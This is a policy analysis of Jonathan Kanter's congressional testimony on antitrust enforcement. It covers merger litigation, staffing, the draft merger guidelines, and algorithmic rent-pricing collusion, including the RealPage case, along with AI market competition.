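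Issa objected that one part of the government had written to another, and that Kanter's staff had then turned the letter "into black lines". Kanter replied that Congress itself had set up a process for the Division to comment on competition issues in trade talks. He said his aim was to enforce "U.S. laws in U.S. courts", a phrase he used at least half a dozen times that morning. The aim is sensible, but in this answer Kanter did not tell Issa what he had objected to in the draft chapter.

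### Wins and losses

Jordan said the Division had lost three merger challenges under Kanter and won one. Lee had made a similar complaint in writing after the 2022 hearing, citing "a string of recent losses" over mergers, wage-fixing and agreements between employers not to hire each other's workers. Lee asked what Kanter was doing to pick the right cases. The Department of Justice replied only that the Division "is guided by the facts and the law" in all its enforcement decisions.

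Kanter used a different count in his 2023 statement, writing that over two years the Division had identified nearly two dozen mergers that risked substantially lessening competition and had challenged eight of them in court. He did not list the eight, but his 2022 and 2023 statements and their footnotes include eight suits that fit that description.

| Deal | Suit filed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American Airlines and JetBlue (alliance) | September 2021 | Won, May 2023 |
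| Penguin Random House and Simon & Schuster | November 2021 | Won, October 2022 |
| U.S. Sugar and Imperial Sugar | November 2021 | Lost, September 2022 |
| UnitedHealth and Change Healthcare | February 2022 | Lost, September 2022 |
| Verzatec and Crane Composites | March 2022 | Companies gave up the deal, May 2022 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton and EverWatch | June 2022 | Lost, October 2022 |
| Assa Abloy and a Spectrum Brands division | September 2022 | Settled, May 2023 |
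| JetBlue and Spirit | March 2023 | On trial at the time of the hearing; won, January 2024 |

Jordan's count is correct if it covers only mergers that a judge had ruled on. It leaves out the American–JetBlue case because the two airlines had agreed to coordinate flights and share revenue in the Northeast, and neither was buying the other. Kanter called their alliance a "de facto merger" in his opening remarks and later, answering Issa, "a merger of airlines". If it was a merger, Jordan should have counted two wins; otherwise, Kanter had challenged seven mergers rather than eight. The Division had filed the airline and publishing suits shortly before the Senate confirmed Kanter, so he inherited both of the cases he could claim as courtroom victories that day.

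The larger figure is harder to check because the 2023 statement names only six deals. Even two dozen would be about half of one percent of the nearly 4,700 transactions companies reported in those two fiscal years. Kanter was right that a deal abandoned under pressure preserves competition at little cost, and a tally of court rulings leaves such deals out. But his statement mentions none of the three defeats, and his replies to Lee and Jordan do not explain how he chose cases.

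In the sugar case, an employee of the Department of Agriculture had testified that she expected the merger to benefit consumers. Lee asked whether this was the "whole of government" approach that Kanter championed. The written reply said that she had testified in a personal capacity and that the judge's decision contradicted "well-settled antitrust law". The appeals court upheld the decision in July 2023.

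Jordan also cited a criminal case over chicken prices, in which prosecutors went to trial three times, got two hung juries and then lost. The Division had brought those charges in 2020, before Kanter led it, but he was in charge when it decided to try the case a third time. Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat who supported Kanter, praised the Division for indicting four managers of home healthcare agencies in Maine and called them "lawbreakers", although a jury had acquitted all four in March 2023. Kanter did not correct him, and spoke instead about a school nurse who could not take a better job because of an agreement between employers.

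Several members were more worried that the Division would wrongly block JetBlue's merger with Spirit than that it would lose the case. Correa noted that JetBlue was losing money and wondered how it would survive without Spirit. Massie said his constituents relied on low-cost airlines, which sometimes have to merge to stay in business. Kanter told Glenn Ivey, a Maryland Democrat, that the law has a defence for failing firms if the companies meet certain conditions. The Division won the case two months later, and Spirit filed for bankruptcy in November 2024 and again in August 2025. The bankruptcies bear out the concern about Spirit's financial health, though they do not prove that the merger would have saved it.

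### The draft merger guidelines

The Division and the FTC had published their draft merger guidelines in July 2023, and members of both parties raised objections. Massie read a statement by the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a conservative group, which accused the agencies of "legal adventurism" and of departing from precedent based on consumer welfare. Correa put into the record an article in which Larry Summers, a Treasury secretary under Bill Clinton, likened the draft to a war on business. He and Scott Fitzgerald, a Wisconsin Republican, also submitted letters from trade groups opposing a separate proposal, which would have required companies to supply much more information when they report a planned merger.

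Kanter's main defence of the merger guidelines was that they were the first to cite Supreme Court cases. He said the agencies had written them "first and foremost for the rule of law", and that markets had changed a great deal since the last full revision in 2010. He also said the public had submitted tens of thousands of comments, overwhelmingly in favour. In his prepared statement, he had written more cautiously of "many thousands" and acknowledged some thoughtful criticism.

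The draft guidelines' citations, unlike public enthusiasm, bear on whether the guidelines state the law correctly, but they help Kanter less than he suggested. The Supreme Court has decided very few merger cases since the 1970s, so the draft relied heavily on rulings from the 1960s, when the justices ruled against mergers between companies with modest market shares. The Court has never overruled those decisions, and Kanter could fairly call them binding. His critics could reply that lower courts have for decades asked for more economic evidence than those decisions required, and that a company planning a merger needs to know what a judge will do today.

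Fitzgerald, who also sat on the Financial Services Committee, asked about bank mergers. President Biden had called for a plan for reviewing them by January 2022, and Kanter conceded that the work was "still underway". He justified the work by recalling that in 1995, when the existing guidelines were issued, people queued for a teller on Fridays and got a free toaster for opening an account. Kanter did not dispute Fitzgerald's earlier point that concentration in local banking markets had barely changed since 1995.

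The agencies issued the final merger guidelines in December 2023. In February 2025, President Trump's Republican FTC chair, Andrew Ferguson, kept them in force. His decision suggests the guidelines were less partisan than Massie's opening statement implied.

### Staff and money

Kanter asked Congress for money at both oversight hearings. In 2022, he told Klobuchar that the Division's greatest problem was a lack of resources and that it needed "more band-aids and more scotch tape", as Marx reported. As evidence, he said the Division had ended the 2021 fiscal year with 352 fewer employees than in 1979, although the economy had grown enormously.

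The Merger Filing Fee Modernization Act, which became law in December 2022, was meant to help fund the Antitrust Division. It cut the fee for the smallest notified deals from $45,000 to $30,000 and raised the fee for the largest from $280,000 to $2.25 million. Kanter told the House that the change kept the Division's burden on taxpayers "quite minimal". But higher fees do not automatically pay for more lawyers, because Congress decides each year how much the Division may spend.

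By November 2023 the Division had made up some of its staffing gap since 1979. Jerrold Nadler of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, said that it had around 1,000 staff in 1979 and little more than half as many in 2023. Kanter then told him that it had "over 200 fewer people" than in 1979, compared with more than 350 fewer when he arrived. Based on Nadler's 1979 figure, the Division had about 650 people when Kanter started, roughly two thirds of its 1979 staff, and up to about 800, or four fifths, two years later. Tech Oversight (2022), a group that campaigns against the large technology companies, also gave about 650 for 2021.

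Nadler nevertheless repeated that the division had "half the staff", and Jayapal said the same. Kanter offered to look up the numbers but did not correct the claim. He was unlikely to argue with members who wanted to increase his funding, but the true figures were a better argument for it because they showed that he had been able to hire. Nadler also credited him with reviewing a record 3,500 transactions in his first year, but that record was set in the fiscal year that ended in September 2021, before he took office.

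The comparison with 1979 uses an unusually busy year as its baseline, since the Division was then fighting enormous monopolization cases against both IBM and AT&T. Merger filings had also fallen sharply since Kanter's first plea. He reported nearly 3,000 for the 2022 fiscal year and nearly 4,700 for 2022 and 2023 together, which implies about 1,700 in 2023. His better argument was that cases had become more complicated, with far more data to examine. He also said, in both 2022 and 2023, that the return on money spent on enforcement would be "the envy of Wall Street", but he never showed how he had calculated it.

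Joe Neguse, a Colorado Democrat who had led the fee bill in the House with Buck, warned that the Republicans' spending bill would defeat the fee bill's purpose by cutting the Division's budget. The House Rules Committee was taking up the spending bill the same day. Neguse asked how the cuts would affect the Division's work. Kanter said that more resources would let the Division do more, but he did not name any investigation or post he would have to give up.

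The next day the House refused to take up the spending bill, and Congress never enacted the deep cuts. In March 2024 it gave the Division $233 million for the fiscal year, up from $225 million the year before but below the White House's request of about $325 million.

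## What he told Congress about AI, and what followed

Kanter testified about AI at only one hearing, in the House on 14 November 2023. He addressed it in one paragraph of his prepared statement, one sentence of his oral opening and one answer to Glenn Ivey, a Maryland Democrat. ChatGPT, which had set off a rush of investment in AI, was then almost a year old, and President Biden had signed an executive order on AI two weeks earlier.

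### The prepared statement

Kanter wrote that he expected AI to have "huge competitive impacts". He worried that it would concentrate markets further and strengthen "powerful incumbents that already have the scale needed to compete and innovate", though he didn't name any. This wording slightly weakens his argument, because if innovation in AI needs scale, a company has a legitimate reason to be big.

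Kanter wanted to protect competition in both the core technology, meaning hardware, interfaces and data, and the products that use it, such as tools for medical diagnosis. Hardware here is mainly the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, and interfaces are the connections that let one company's software use another's. A start-up may build the best diagnostic tool on the market and still fail if its only supplier of chips or medical scans sells a competing tool. He had made much the same argument about app stores in 2022.

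He cited Biden's executive order in support. The order directed agencies to address concentrated control of key inputs, which fits his paragraph on AI well. It also directed them to stop unlawful collusion, which he did not mention in that paragraph.

Kanter's most concrete statement was that the Division had hired data scientists "for the first time ever". They were to analyse how companies use AI and help the Division use it in its own investigations. Lawyers and economists can show that prices rose after a group of companies bought the same software, but learning why requires examining the code and the data. Kanter did not say how many data scientists he had hired or what they had worked on, so members could not tell whether he had set up a new department or hired a handful of people.

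In his oral opening, which the department published as *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Opening Statement*, Kanter discussed AI in a single sentence, saying the Division was "building the technical and substantive infrastructure" to address competition questions about AI and "other complex digital tools". He did not mention any danger from AI, so a member who had not read the written statement had little reason to ask about one.

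### Ivey's question and tipping

Ivey, who had noticed the new scientists, said that AI was moving very rapidly and that he always worried about government failing to keep up, according to the House Judiciary Committee's transcript. He wanted to know what Kanter was doing about it. Kanter replied that the first task was to "understand how the stuff works", since people use the term AI for many different things. He then said that very large collections of data "could lead markets to tip or become a barrier to entry".

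A market tips when it shifts to one or a few dominant firms because each gain in users or data makes the next gain easier. Suppose two apps turn doctors' dictation into written notes, one with 1,000 doctors and the other with 800, and both learn from the mistakes their doctors correct. The larger app collects more corrections, so after some months it makes fewer mistakes. New customers choose it, some of the smaller app's doctors switch, and the gap in corrections widens until the smaller app cannot catch up. A newcomer is even worse off because it starts with no corrections, so it must either sell an inferior product for years or pay for data that its rival gets free.

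The process can also stall. If the millionth correction barely improves the software, the smaller company will catch up, and it may be able to buy recordings from hospitals in the meantime. Kanter was therefore right to say "could". But he didn't say which AI markets he thought might tip, or how the Division would recognise one in time to act.

He also left most of Ivey's question unanswered, since keeping up with a technology takes more than understanding it. Nine days later, Ivey's office publicised the worry in *Glenn Ivey Raises Concerns That 'The Government Isn't Able To Keep Up'* (2023), which quoted no reassurance from Kanter.

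### Algorithmic collusion

Ivey then turned to collusion. Earlier in the hearing, Buck had recalled a law school case about six petrol station owners who met on Monday mornings to set the price in their town. Ivey wondered what would happen when software shared the information instead, without "the traditional human communications". He was short of time and moved on to non-compete clauses before Kanter could answer.

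He would have had relevant work to discuss. Nadler had mentioned in his opening statement that the Division was investigating collusion among landlords, and the Division was about to file its views on rent-setting software with a Tennessee court.

Suppose two landlords in a town each own 100 similar flats, and each lets 90 of them at $1,500 a month and collects $135,000. If only one raises the rent to $1,600, some tenants move to the other landlord's flats, and the one who raised it lets only 80 flats and collects $128,000. If both raise it, tenants have fewer places to go, so each landlord lets 87 flats and collects $139,200. Both would gain from the higher rent, but neither wants to raise it first.

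Now both buy the same pricing software and give it their private records, including the rents tenants actually pay and the flats about to fall vacant. The software can recommend $1,600 to both, and each landlord can accept, expecting that the other has had similar advice. One might still be tempted to drop back to $1,500, let 94 flats and take $141,000, but that works only until the other notices. Bill Baer, who headed the Division under President Obama, has pointed out that software that tracks prices closely exposes anyone who undercuts a cartel, and that cartels last longer when cheats are easy to catch.

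Shared software also has legitimate uses, such as forecasting demand better than a landlord with a spreadsheet can, and it may recommend a lower rent when flats are empty. RealPage, the Texas company whose software was at issue in Tennessee, said that its customers were free to reject its recommendations. The arrangement is suspect because businesses that should be competing pool their private data.

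The Division set out its position on 15 November, the day after the hearing, in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2023), which lists Kanter first among its signatories. Tenants had sued RealPage and many landlords. The government was not a party to the case, but it may give a court its view of the law. It argued that price fixing by algorithm deserves the same condemnation as price fixing by handshake, phone or email: "Automating an anticompetitive scheme does not make it less anticompetitive." It also argued that if the tenants' allegations were true, the scheme was illegal "per se", so they would not have to prove its effect on the market.

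The government's theory addresses only part of what Ivey asked. Under that theory, landlords who knowingly put their private data into a common system, expecting their competitors to do the same, have made an agreement even if they never meet. Ivey's question also covered programs that have no common owner and share no private data, but separately learn that cutting prices is unprofitable.

Baer took up that harder case a month later, on 13 December 2023, before Klobuchar's antitrust subcommittee. *Written Testimony of Bill Baer* begins with a simpler case from his time in office. Two sellers of posters on Amazon had met and agreed to use the same pricing algorithm, and the Division prosecuted them as it would any other price fixers. But if each company sets its own software to maximise profit, and the programs track public prices and stop discounting, there may be no agreement for a prosecutor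 to prove. The Supreme Court said in 1993 that such parallel pricing is "not in itself unlawful". Baer feared that algorithms could sustain it even in markets with many sellers, where it used to collapse. He wrote that "we are in a world of hurt" if the Sherman Act does not reach it.

He wanted the agencies to inspect merging companies' algorithms and see how each reacts to the other's prices, a job for the data scientists Kanter had hired. He also suggested a law to hold companies responsible when they know, or should know, that their software produces collusion. Klobuchar was sympathetic. Lee preferred to enforce existing law, but he too doubted that it would work fast enough, according to Mintz's *Senators Consider Reforms to Antitrust Law to Address Algorithmic Price-Fixing and Self-Preferencing*. Early in 2024 Klobuchar introduced a bill that would have let courts presume an agreement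 when competitors share private data through a pricing algorithm. It did not pass in that Congress, and it would not have settled the case that worried Baer most, because separate programs can produce collusion without shared data.

Nobody from the Division testified that day. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The New Invisible Hand* (2023) lists Baer, Alford and three people from research and civil rights groups as witnesses.

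### RealPage in court

The Division made the same argument in other private suits. In March 2024, it sent its RealPage filing to a court in Washington state that was hearing a case about Yardi, a rival maker of rent software. It also argued the point in a suit over room prices at casino hotels. The judges disagreed. The Tennessee judge let the tenants' main case proceed in December 2023 but declined to treat the scheme as illegal per se. The judge in the Yardi case accepted the per se rule a year later. The casino case failed in September 2024, in part because the guests who sued had not alleged that the software pooled the hotels' private data.

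In August 2024 the Division and eight states, listed in Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Rages Against the Machine* (2024), sued RealPage. Attorney General Merrick Garland said that using software to share information "does not immunize this scheme from Sherman Act liability", as quoted in More Perfect Union's *DOJ Takes Aim at RealPage*. The same article calls the suit the first federal antitrust case to centre on an algorithm's role, though the poster prosecution was arguably the first.

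Because people rent in one city at a time, a few companies could rig a local market even if the national rental market is far too big to rig, as RealPage's defenders argued. More Perfect Union cites an estimate that RealPage's customers control 70 percent of the market in metropolitan Phoenix. It also notes that American rents had risen nearly 20 percent since 2019, but this is poor evidence against RealPage because prices in general had risen by at least as much. In December 2024, the White House's economic advisers tried to isolate the effect of pricing software and estimated that it added about $70 a month to the average affected tenant's rent.

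The Division was more cautious in its own lawsuit than in its advice to other courts. It did not ask the judge to apply the per se rule, so it had to prove harm to competition. It also accused RealPage of monopolizing the market for the software. It argued that landlords who join supply more data, which improves the recommendations and attracts more landlords, so an honest competitor without such data struggles to win customers. This Section 2 claim applied Kanter's answer to Ivey about tipping to the practice Ivey had raised next.

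No judge ruled on it, because the Trump administration agreed to settle in November 2025. RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to recommend rents. It could still train its models on such data, but only once the data were at least a year old. Under guidance that the Division withdrew in February 2023, businesses had generally felt safe exchanging data more than three months old, so the new limit is much stricter. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. It also agreed to accept a court-appointed monitor and help the government's case against property managers, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires RealPage End Sharing Competitively Sensitive Information*. The terms needed a judge's approval after a public comment period.

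Morrison Foerster had predicted that scrutiny of pricing software would probably continue whoever won the 2024 election, and it did. The settlement is a sensible remedy because it targets the pooled data and still lets landlords use software. But a settlement sets no precedent, and Kanter had told Congress that he brought cases partly to get rulings on modern markets.

### No testimony in 2024

Kanter does not appear to have testified to any committee in 2024. The Department of Justice's *Congressional Testimony*, which lists appearances by the Division's officials, includes him only at the oversight hearings of 2022 and 2023. Klobuchar's subcommittee held a hearing on antitrust enforcement on 17 December 2024, but the witnesses were Alford, another law professor and a former state enforcer, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Continuing a Bipartisan Path Forward for Antitrust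 Enforcement and Reform* (2024). Kanter was leaving office that week, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Congratulates Assistant Attorney General Kanter on His Leadership* (2024).

Kanter eventually answered the House's written questions, but too late for the printed record. The Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee list his responses on their page for the hearing. The questions came from Buck, Fitzgerald, Johnson, Nadler and Correa. Ivey did not use the written round to get an answer on collusion.

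Kanter gave a fuller account of AI on 30 May 2024 at a Stanford University workshop on AI and competition, covered in Legal Newsline's *Assistant Attorney General highlights antitrust concerns at AI competition workshop* (2024). He said that computing power, like data, is an advantage for companies that are already dominant, and he warned of feedback effects, as he had to Ivey. He also discussed the writers and artists whose work trains AI models, a subject missing from his testimony. He argued that if only a few companies buy such work, they can pay very little for it. He had won the Penguin Random House case on similar reasoning about authors, so he could easily have made the point to the House six months earlier.

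He also did not discuss the partnerships through which large companies were investing in AI start-ups without acquiring them, though Microsoft had already committed billions of dollars to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He did not ask Congress for any law on AI.

He did not mention AI safety, and no member asked about it, although the executive order he cited deals at length with testing powerful models and preventing their misuse. His silence is understandable because the Division does not regulate product safety, but its view would have been useful on whether AI companies can legally agree to delay a risky model until it passes certain tests. Such companies would be competitors agreeing to restrict what they sell, which Section 1 of the Sherman Act may forbid.

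An answer Kanter gave on another subject suggests he would not have been lenient. Hageman, who had environmental policies in mind, asked whether a desirable social policy does not excuse an antitrust violation. "Absolutely, that is correct," he said. By that reasoning, a safety motive would not make an otherwise illegal agreement legal. Companies might still defend common tests by arguing that they improve products, as industries do with technical standards, but they would have had to guess the Division's view.

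### Later evidence on AI and competition

Congress kept returning to the subject after Kanter left. In February 2025 his successor, Gail Slater, gave Grassley only a general account of her plans, writing, in an echo of Trump, that she would enforce the law "vigorously and fairly, with clear rules". Hawley, who sat on the committee that considered her nomination, has since chaired a hearing on AI "surveillance pricing", according to Rev's *Senate Hearing on Surveillance Pricing*. Sellers who practice it use personal data to estimate how much each customer will pay. This danger differs from the one Kanter described but is related to it, because a seller can overcharge its keenest customers only if no rival offers them a better price.

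In April 2025 the House subcommittee that had questioned Kanter held a hearing on competition in AI. Joseph Coniglio of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies, argued against special competition rules for AI. Much of what has happened to AI models since 2023 supports him. In December 2026 the strongest models available to the public come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Only Google was an established giant when Kanter testified, and it had far more user data than the other two. The best models that anyone can download and run come from Chinese companies and are some months behind. If user data were decisive, Google should have a clear lead by now.

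User data matter less for general AI models than in the dictation example because these models learn first from text that many companies can collect. Kanter's mechanism has held up better in narrower markets. In 2025, Judge Mehta declined to break up Google but ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors, which makes little sense unless such data help keep rivals out. Coniglio's side can reply that Mehta did this under existing law, the Sherman Act of 1890.

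Kanter's written statement has held up better than his answer to Ivey because it put hardware first. A new company can evidently build a leading AI model, but it has to rent computing power from larger companies, several of which sell competing models. By the end of 2025 Anthropic had agreed to buy computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and OpenAI from Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon. Some of these suppliers had also invested in the start-ups they supply. Nvidia makes most of the chips.

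That does not yet prove harm. The cloud companies compete for this business, and Google's own chips give buyers an alternative to Nvidia. But an enforcer would look there first, and Kanter's Division seems to have thought so too. In June 2024, according to press reports, the Division and the FTC agreed that the Division would take the lead on Nvidia while the FTC looked at Microsoft and OpenAI. When Kanter left six months later, the Division had not brought a case against Nvidia.
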